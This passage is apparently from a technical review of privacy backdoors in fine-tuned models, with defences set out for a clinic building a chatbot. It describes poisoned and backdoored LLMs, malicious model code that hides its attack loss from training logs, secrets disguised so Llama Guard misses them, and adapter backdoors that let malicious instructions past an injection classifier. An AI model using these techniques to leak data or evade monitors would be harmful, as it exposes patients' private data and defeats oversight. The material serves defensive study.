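The researchers calculated the leakage rather than estimating it by repeating the attack on many models. This avoids sampling error, but the calculation depends on the backdoor staying intact. If the victim initializes the final layer randomly, noise could change which wrong class the model predicts for the target. The researchers ignored that risk after a rough calculation. Test accuracy was also low, at most 43% when only the final layer was trained and 52% with three layers.

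Feng and Tramèr conclude that large values of ε are unsafe if the publisher is untrusted, but their own distributions suggest the danger is more moderate. At ε = 8, the attack would find about 3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and would guess correctly about 73% of the time if members and non-members were equally common. The lower limit of 5.8 comes from a false-positive rate of around one in ten million, where the attack almost never finds a member but is very reliable when it does. The leak is real, but much smaller than the same backdoor causes without DP.

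### What this means for better proofs

Researchers have proved that a model leaks less if nobody sees the intermediate steps of training, but only for restricted kinds of loss function, such as strongly convex ones, which have a single lowest point. The loss of a neural network doesn't have this shape. Feng and Tramèr's result means that any much stronger proof for neural networks must include assumptions that rule out backdoors.

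Annamalai showed that no improvement can hold for every loss function. He constructed a loss whose gradient keeps a running record of the evidence about the target. At each step, it decodes the record from the current weights, adds the evidence from the latest update, and stores the new total in the next weights. The final weights then reveal as much about the target as the whole training history. Nobody would normally train with such a loss, so better proofs for ordinary models remain possible.

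*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) finds that hiding the intermediate training steps gives no extra privacy when batches are large enough relative to the noise. With small batches it may help, but a record's leakage levels off above zero as training continues.

A base model can also bring leakage close to the limit that differential privacy allows without a handmade backdoor. Annamalai and De Cristofaro pretrained networks on data similar to the private data, so that ordinary records produced small gradients and the target record's gradient stood out. They trained 100 models with the target and 100 without it, and measured the leakage from the final models at a theoretical ε of 10.

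| Private data | Ordinary starting weights | Pretrained starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.41 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 4.96 |
| CIFAR-10, training only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet | 7.69 | 8.30 |

(The last row is based on 1,000 models.) An honest developer might prepare a specialised base model in much the same way, as with the head start in PreCurious. If the victim trains only the last layer, leakage is already close to the theoretical limit with ordinary starting weights. It therefore seems unwise to count on actual leakage being far below that limit, even when the publisher is honest.

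### Audits from 2025 and 2026

An audit with a weak attack can make a model look much safer than it is. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), random canaries gave estimates of ε below 0.5 for image models with a theoretical ε as high as 8. Optimized canaries made some estimates several times higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) explains that tight audits of a final model typically use artificial datasets, which can make the model useless.

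Researchers are also auditing fine-tuned language models. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) fine-tunes GPT-2 on Enron emails at ε = 4 or 8 and examines how measured leakage varies with training settings. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) covers LoRA and full fine-tuning. These audits place canaries in the data but don't tamper with the base model, so low measured leakage is weak evidence of safety against a hostile publisher.

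Modi and colleagues propose a way to lower the measured leakage without changing the theoretical ε. Their method periodically scores each record, for example by the length of its gradient or by how far the model's prediction is from its label, and drops the highest-scoring records. Each score depends only on that record and the privately trained model. If two datasets differ in one record and the method drops the same number of records from each, they still differ in at most one, so the original privacy proof still holds.

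The filter reduced leakage, as measured with canaries placed in the data, to about zero with little loss of accuracy. Modi and colleagues stress that this result reflects only the attacks available so far. The filter might also catch the target of Feng and Tramèr's backdoor, because the target has a huge gradient and the model's prediction for it is confidently wrong. But clipping shortens every gradient longer than C to length C, so a publisher who knew about the filter could probably make the target less conspicuous without weakening the attack much.

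### The claim that loss queries get around DP-SGD

Al Mamun and colleagues claim that their poisoning attack can recover a secret despite DP-SGD. They agree that DP-SGD stops the model from writing the secret. But they argue that the poison still leaves the true number with a lower loss than similar numbers, and that an attacker can detect this by querying the loss. For each candidate number s, the attacker changes some digits and computes

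score(s) = (average loss on the altered numbers − loss on s) / loss on s

The true secret should have the highest score.

If this worked at a small ε, it would contradict the mathematics of DP, which covers every later computation on the finished model, including loss queries. Suppose a secret is equally likely to be any of n values and occurs in only one record. If that record were missing, the model would contain no information about the secret, so an attacker's guess would be right with probability 1/n. With the record present, the probability can be at most

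e^ε / n + δ

This is about 0.3% plus δ for a six-digit secret at ε = 8, and about 0.002% plus δ for a nine-digit number at ε = 10.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 with one nine-digit number. They used the stronger version of their attack, in which the attacker changes the loss function. The guarantee also covers this version, as long as the program still clips each record's gradient and adds enough noise.

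| Noise multiplier σ | ε | Loss on validation text | Position of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | In the top 100 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | In the top 100 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | In the top 50 |
| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.20 | In the top 5 |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.90 | First |
| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.71 | First |

The value of ε explains the main result. The secret came first only when the noise was so small that the paper lists ε as infinite, so there was no privacy guarantee to break. The claim that the attack works while the model remains useful also depends on these settings, mainly the last one.

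The result at ε = 10 is hard to interpret. The secret scored 0.67 standard deviations below the average for the other candidates. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about three-quarters of the others scored higher, so the secret could be in the top 100 only if there were fewer than about 135 candidates. With so few candidates, a random ranking would usually put it in the top 100 too. The paper's text also contradicts the table, describing the secret as absent from the top 100 when the noise was high.

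The paper doesn't give δ, the number of candidates, how many records contained the secret, or whether ε applies to a record or a person, so readers can't compare the result at ε = 10 with the theoretical limit. At ε = 100 and 500, the limit is too loose to matter. Al Mamun and colleagues conclude that DP does not protect the shape of the loss around a secret, but that shape depends entirely on the model's weights, which DP protects.

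### DP-SGD against the query-repeating backdoor

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* tests DP-SGD against its backdoor. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 5,000 mathematics problems. They measured how closely its answers to the extraction instruction matched the training queries, and how many of 500 test problems it solved.

| Training | Average match ratio | Test problems solved |
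|---|---|---|
| Without DP | 50.9% | 14.0% |
| ε = 100 | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| ε = 50 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| ε = 16 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| ε = 8 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| ε = 4 | 0.9% | 1.2% |

The extraction failed even at ε = 100, where the formal guarantee is practically meaningless. DP-SGD also increased memory use and training time by about half.

Some of this protection may come from damage to the model. In a separate test on the same kind of data, a model with no backdoor and no DP had a match ratio of 19.5% because it could write plausible openings for mathematics questions. The models trained with DP scored far below that, so they may have lost the ability to write such questions. The results with DP therefore don't show whether a private model tuned well enough to learn the task would resist the backdoor at a large ε.

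This attack also requires the model to learn many queries in detail, which is difficult with noisy gradients. The membership backdoor only has to reveal one bit about one record, and it concentrates all the influence the record is allowed on that bit. DP-SGD with a large ε can defeat the first attack while the membership backdoor still performs close to its theoretical limit.

### Protecting a record or protecting a person

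The ε that developers report usually protects one record, but a person may have many. If a hospital trains on separate clinical notes, a patient with eight notes has eight records. The protection weakens as the number of records grows, so a guarantee of ε = 1 for each note becomes ε = 8 for this patient, and a δ of 0.00001 can rise to about 0.017. Under the Gaussian limit, an attack with a 0.1% false-positive rate could identify at most 0.24% of patients with one note each, but up to about 17% of patients with eight.

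A secret that occurs in several records loses protection in the same way. At ε = 8, the guarantee limits an attacker's chance of guessing a six-digit code to about 0.3% if the code occurs once, but with two occurrences the limit exceeds 100% and so has no effect. Even the very strict ε = 0.05 in the PreCurious tests would become an effective ε of 5 for an email address in 100 separate records.

User-level privacy treats all of one person's data as a single unit. The training program samples people instead of records, combines each person's gradients into one, and clips it to length C before adding noise. The resulting ε covers everything a person contributed. User-level privacy usually lowers accuracy, because a dataset has fewer people than records and a patient with 50 notes can influence the model no more than a patient with one.

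The hospital also has to know which records belong to whom. That is easy for numbered patient files but harder for emails, where one person's details may appear in many other people's messages. Protecting each sender doesn't fully protect a phone number that 50 colleagues have quoted.

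## Protecting private data when fine-tuning someone else's model

Suppose a clinic has 5,000 messages from patients, each with a reply from its staff, and wants a chatbot that drafts such replies. It downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on its own computers and puts the chatbot on its website. The model's publisher may have tampered with the weights or the code. Anyone who can register as a patient can write messages that end up in the training data. Differential privacy would limit what either attacker learns about any one patient, but it often makes the model much less accurate, so the clinic's other choices matter too.

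### Choosing and downloading a model

A checksum is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the checksum, so the clinic can use the checksum to confirm that it has the file the publisher listed. A digital signature also confirms that someone with the publisher's secret key approved the file. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend signed model files in their survey, along with reproducible builds, which let outsiders check that published software matches its source code.

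How much this helps depends on how the attacker reaches the clinic. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes three routes for malicious code, which tampered weights could also take. If an attacker swaps the file on a mirror site or in a download cache, the official checksum exposes the change. If an attacker takes over a trusted developer's account, they can replace the checksum along with the model, and only a signature made with a key kept elsewhere would reveal it. If an attacker copies a popular model, tampers with it and openly publishes it as an improved version, the copy's checksum and signature are valid despite the tampering.

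Signatures therefore prove who published a model, but not that the publisher is honest. Furukawa and Oprea say companies can reduce the risk by getting base models directly from trusted sources. For the clinic, this means using the original developer's release instead of a stranger's modified version. The clinic should also record the exact version it tested, because a publisher can change the files later. A general model may be safer than one already tuned on medical conversations, since PreCurious showed that this earlier tuning can increase leakage even when the model looks helpful.

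### Loading a model without running its code

Some model files, such as those in the common Python format pickle, can run commands as soon as someone opens them. The safetensors format avoids this problem because it stores only numbers.

The clinic's software also needs instructions for computing with those numbers. Standard libraries include these instructions for common model designs, but publishers of newer designs often supply their own Python files. Users let these files run with a setting such as `trust_remote_code=True`. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 developer discussions and found that many users thought this setting only let the library read a model's description.

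Siddiq and colleagues found over 45,000 repositories with code that runs when someone loads the model. The table shows how common such repositories are on five model hubs and what each hub checked as of October 2025.

| Hub | Repositories with their own code | Checks on uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 (1.7%) | Automatic scans for malware, dangerous pickle files and exposed passwords |
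| OpenCSG | 6,165 (3.2%) | Optional moderation, no documented scans |
| ModelScope | 3,193 (4.6%) | No documented scans |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 (100%) | No documented scans |
| OpenMMLab | 16 (100%) | Maintainers review each contribution |

The clinic will probably choose a popular model, and the problem is more common among those than the 1.7% figure for Hugging Face suggests. Li and colleagues' study of malicious model code found that nearly half of 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face required users to run code supplied with the model.

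Hugging Face checks more than the other hubs, but its scanners search for known patterns and mostly examine the model files. Siddiq and colleagues ran several of these scanners on the repositories they had collected, and the scanners found nothing in the code that runs when a model loads. A verified badge on Hugging Face confirms an organization's identity but doesn't show that its models are safe.

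The clinic can avoid this risk by choosing a safetensors model that a standard library already supports. This prevents keys and passwords from being stolen through model code, but doesn't protect against tampered weights. The clinic also has to trust the training script, which was the source of the attack Song and colleagues described in 2017.

#### Sandboxes and code review

If the clinic must run a publisher's code, it can use a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the internet or other files. This stops the code from sending patient messages to a stranger or stealing passwords from the computer. None of the five hubs provides a comprehensive sandbox, so the clinic would have to set up its own.

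A sandbox doesn't stop code that hides data in the model, because the clinic itself takes the model out of the sandbox and puts it online. Li and colleagues assumed the training machine had no outside connection, and their attack still worked. The code performs ordinary calculations that a sandbox must allow for any training run.

Reviewing the code is also difficult. Li and colleagues scanned their malicious code with four security tools, Bandit, Semgrep, ModelScan and YARA, and got no alerts. Such tools often flag harmless code, too. When Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit on the Hugging Face repositories, 78% of its alerts concerned a routine Python statement for checking assumptions.

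AI reviewers did little better. Li and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to review the project 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times, and neither identified the data theft. The instructions asked for a general safety review and didn't mention backdoors, so a more specific request might have worked better. In one typical review, the AI usefully flagged the code's unusual handling of gradients as a high risk, but only because it might make training unstable. A clinic that refused any code with non-standard gradient handling would have rejected this model, even without knowing what the code was for. Most of the students who received malicious code in the GradLock study didn't inspect it closely enough to apply such a rule.

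The clinic can't rely on the training log either. The malicious code gives the training program this loss:

L(reported) = L(main) + (L(attack) − sg(L(attack)))

Here sg returns its input unchanged but makes the program treat it as a constant when computing gradients. The bracket is therefore always zero, and the logged loss is just the loss on the clinic's own task. The bracket's gradient isn't zero, because the program differentiates the first L(attack) and ignores the second. Training therefore lowers the attack's loss, even though that loss doesn't appear in the log.

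The attack increased training time by 13.8% and memory use by 134 megabytes, which the clinic would be unlikely to notice without a run without the attack for comparison. Li and colleagues suggest that unusually large updates in particular layers, or extra branches in the program's record of its calculations, might reveal the code, but they didn't test either check.

### Checking the weights before training

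An inspector could compare the base model's losses on the clinic's records with an official copy's losses on the same records, which should reveal the attack by Wen and colleagues but not PreCurious. The inspector could also look for the odd patterns that handmade data traps leave in the weights.

Most backdoor scanners look for a trigger. Neural Cleanse does this for classifiers, and DECREE does it for image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers. But the base models in PreCurious and in the attack by Wen and colleagues have no trigger for these scanners to find.

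A clinic that scans only the downloaded model could miss even an ordinary backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes one in an image encoder that stays dormant until the victim adapts the model to a new task. Privacy backdoors raise the same problem because they also take effect when the victim trains on private data.

#### Scanning downloaded adapters

The clinic might download a LoRA adapter as well as a base model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested two ways to scan adapters without knowing the trigger. The adapters came from a classifier that detects malicious instructions to chatbots. Adding 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training set, was enough to make the classifier let malicious instructions through whenever they began with a particular technical citation.

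One scanner puts various phrases in front of the inputs and looks for changes in the answers. It perfectly separated 34 clean and poisoned adapters when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it still caught 83–87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. The scanner worked on a larger model without adjustment, but one of its two measures failed completely on a trigger made of common words.

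The other scanner measures how much the weight changes vary in size across the adapter. It was perfect on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUC fell to 0.65 on one with 7 billion, where random starting values affected the weights more than the poison did. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, Lelle had to use a different measure of the weights to separate clean from poisoned adapters. A clinic would therefore need examples of both for the same base model to interpret the results.

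These tests covered ordinary backdoors, so they don't show whether either scanner could find a base model that leaks its later training data.

#### Tests against privacy attacks

Li and colleagues tested two detectors against their key-stealing attack. The first, ONION, removes words that make a query look unnatural. They wrote their trigger as one unbroken string, so ONION had no separate words to remove, and 99.89% of the thefts still succeeded. The second uses gradients to search for a trigger. After 500 steps it had found no working trigger, partly because each trigger contains a scrambled code that gives the search no useful direction.

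Probes for the query-repeating backdoor also miss it if the attacker chose a meaningless trigger. The clinic should therefore take very little reassurance from a clean scan, but a clear warning is a good reason to choose another model.

### Preparing the patients' messages

Removing secrets from the data helps whatever the attacker has done, because a model can't store a phone number that was never in its training data. Software can find most private details. The search rules in the attack by Li and colleagues worked about as well on 18,302 new Enron emails as on the ones described earlier, but they were much less precise for some kinds of detail. Only about one in five passages flagged as postal addresses contained one, and only about one in four flagged as passwords or other credentials did.

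A clinic could protect itself with similar rules and accept that they would delete some harmless text. But such rules only find details with a recognizable format. A patient may describe a rare illness and a recent divorce without giving a name or number, and a neighbour could still recognize her. Deleting phone numbers also does little to hide whether her message was in the training data.

Organizations often fail to remove all the sensitive details from their data. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Canadian regulators that conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained sensitive information despite filtering and human review. In 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company ScatterLab had used private chats that still contained names, phone numbers and addresses.

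The clinic should also remove repeated messages, because repetition makes a secret easier to recover. Filters for poisoned messages protect less well, since the best one Furukawa and Oprea tested missed most of them.

### Choosing how to train

LoRA stops the original data traps and weakens the membership attack by Wen and colleagues, but it has little effect on the query-repeating backdoor and doesn't stop malicious model code. When Li and colleagues froze the last eight blocks of the network and used LoRA on the rest, their malicious code moved its updates to earlier layers and still recovered 99.8% of the secrets. LoRA is a sensible way to save memory, but the clinic shouldn't rely on it for privacy.

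The clinic should also choose its own training settings, because a publisher can recommend ones that suit an attack, as in PreCurious.

#### Computing the loss only on replies

The clinic only needs the model to write replies, so it can leave the tokens in patients' messages out of the loss. The model still reads each message but is trained only to predict the reply. This adds no computation, and it stopped the query-repeating backdoor.

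Furukawa and Oprea tested the same setting against their own poisoning attack, using base models that had not been tampered with. The table shows the share of other users' questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word, first without poisoning and then with it.

| Data and model | Before fine-tuning | Loss on questions and replies | Loss on replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51% | 1.84% → 6.48% | 1.19% → 1.70% |
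| OpenMathInstruct, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36% | 2.31% → 2.77% | 0.93% → 1.07% |
| AceReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34% | 1.19% → 1.28% | 0.61% → 0.38% |
| AceReason, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00% | 1.90% → 6.07% | 0.61% → 0.77% |

Leaving the questions out of the loss reduced leakage in all four cases, and by almost three-quarters or more in the two where poisoning had increased leakage the most. Poisoning still slightly increased near-verbatim leakage in three of the four cases. On a looser measure that also counts paraphrased questions, it increased leakage in all four.

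Some leakage probably remains because the attacker puts a question in the *reply* part of each poisoned record, which still teaches the model to respond to a topic with a question. Real answers also tend to repeat parts of the question, so a model trained only on answers can learn something about the questions too.

The setting doesn't protect anything in the replies, which matters for the clinic because its staff may write "Dear Mrs Novak, your HIV test came back positive". It may not stop data traps either. The loss on a reply depends on the patient's message, so its gradient can still pass through the parts of the network that process the message. A trap stores whatever input produced the gradient. Malicious model code can bypass the setting by adding its own questions and answers.

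Even so, this is probably the easiest useful safeguard for the clinic to use. The clinic needs to check that its training library has applied the setting, since the default can depend on how the data is stored.

#### Hiding the opening words and adding noise

Zhang and colleagues mention that a developer could also counter their backdoor by putting a random token at the start of every training query, which would make the opening words hard for an attacker to guess. But this could make the model less useful, and the attacker could switch to the version of the backdoor that doesn't need opening words.

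If the clinic uses DP-SGD, it needs a small ε that covers all of a patient's messages together. It must also run DP-SGD with code it trusts. Malicious model code could switch the protection off, and a clinic that checked only its own training script would then report a privacy guarantee it didn't have.

### Running the chatbot safely

If the clinic keeps the fine-tuned weights private, an attacker can't read images or text directly from them. This blocks the main version of data traps and most of the methods that hide data in weights. A LoRA adapter also counts as weights, so publishing one would remove this protection.

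The website should return only text, which blocks the tested versions of the membership attacks by Wen and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. But an attacker can still get whole messages or passwords if the backdoor makes the chatbot write them.

#### Limiting queries

Suppose the clinic allows each account 100 questions a day. The table shows how long three attacks would take with one account.

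| Attack | Questions needed | Time with one account |
|---|---|---|
| Key theft through model code (about 850 secrets) | 882 | 9 days |
| Topic requests after poisoning | Up to 41,600 | About 14 months |
| Query-repeating backdoor with 50 opening words | Up to 100,000 | About 2 years and 9 months |

The first attack needs few questions because each secret has its own numbered question. Li and colleagues calculated the total for training on eight processors, each with its own list. The attacker works through each list until four answers in a row fail the built-in check, which takes 850 + 4 × 8 = 882 questions across all eight lists.

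An attacker could get around the limit by opening many accounts, so the clinic should also watch for similar questions from different users. The questions in the key-stealing attack follow a fixed pattern that would be easy to spot in a log. Limits do little against someone who wants to know about one patient, because that may take only a few questions.

#### Filtering the replies

A content filter can block some private details, but an attacker who controls the model's code can disguise them. Li and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a safety model that screens a chatbot's output, on 371 replies from their attack. It let through 23% of the replies when the secrets were in plain text, but 94% when the malicious code made each secret look like a system identifier, using scrambling that the attacker can easily reverse.

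Unlike the designer of a general filter, the clinic knows what data it trained on, so it could compare each reply with the patients' messages and block close matches. Zhang and colleagues suggest research on filters of this kind but don't test one. Such a filter should catch the word-for-word copies that their backdoor produces. But it would miss scrambled secrets, and an attacker might learn from a blocked reply that a guess was right.

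#### Testing with made-up patients

Before the chatbot goes online, the clinic can test it with canaries, which are made-up patient records. The clinic adds some to the training data, leaves others out, and measures whether the finished model responds differently to the two groups. To see whether the base model causes any difference, the clinic can fine-tune another developer's model on the same data and compare the results. The extra training run costs money, but an unusual difference between the models would be a useful warning.

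This test should work best against tampering that affects many records of the same kind, such as the attack by Wen and colleagues. It could easily miss a leak that appears only after a secret trigger, as ordinary audits missed the one Chen and Pattabiraman designed, so a good result is much less informative than a bad one.

### Official guidance and known cases

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is guidance that NIST describes as voluntary. It covers poisoning, privacy attacks and, for generative AI, supply-chain attacks, which target components from third parties (Nextgov, *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks*, 2025). According to the OECD, the taxonomy pairs each category of attack with defences and an assessment of their limits. A privacy backdoor is a privacy attack that arrives through the supply chain,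 so the clinic would need to read the advice on both privacy and supply-chain attacks.

Researchers built the privacy backdoors described so far for their own experiments, and none of their papers documents one in a public model released by an attacker. Criminals have used model hubs for cruder attacks. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier discoveries of malicious models, saved as pickle files, that stole passwords or gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer.

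The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Siddiq and colleagues also scanned the repositories with 7,657 rules for recognizing malware, and 7% of the Hugging Face repositories matched at least one. But 83% of the matches were for a file format used in 3D graphics, and the scan produced no clear evidence of malware. The rules describe known malicious software, so they are unlikely to find code that leaks data through a model, and they can't find tampered weights.

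### Which safeguards work against which attacks

The clinic will need several safeguards, because few safeguards work against more than one or two kinds of attack. Li and colleagues, in their survey of fine-tuning security, tested defences against attacks from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence designed for one stage seldom worked against an attack from another. The table covers attacks on individual records. "Untested" means the studies described here don't test that combination.

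| Safeguard | Malicious model code | Data traps | Base models tampered with for membership inference | Query-repeating backdoor | Poisoned messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official copy with a valid signature | Stops tampering by anyone but the developer | Same | Same | Same | No effect |
| Refusing to run model code | Stops it | Stops only versions that need custom code | No effect | No effect | No effect |
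| Scans and probes before training | Missed it in tests | May reveal handmade patterns | Loss comparison may reveal targeted records, but not PreCurious | Misses a meaningless trigger | No effect |
| Removing secrets from the data | Protects what the clinic removes | Same | Little effect | Protects what the clinic removes | Same |
| LoRA | Little effect | Stops the original design | Weakens some attacks | Little effect | Doesn't reliably help |
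| Loss on replies only | No effect expected | Untested | Untested | Stops it | Weakens topic requests |
| DP-SGD with a small ε for each patient | Limits it, unless the code disables DP-SGD | Limits it | Limits it | Limits it | Limits it |
| Keeping the weights private | Stops only versions that read weights | Stops the main version | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Returning only text | Little effect | Stops the tested query version | Stops the tested versions | No effect | Stops attacks that need probabilities |
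| Limiting queries | Slows it slightly | Slows the query version | Little effect | Slows it greatly | Slows bulk extraction |
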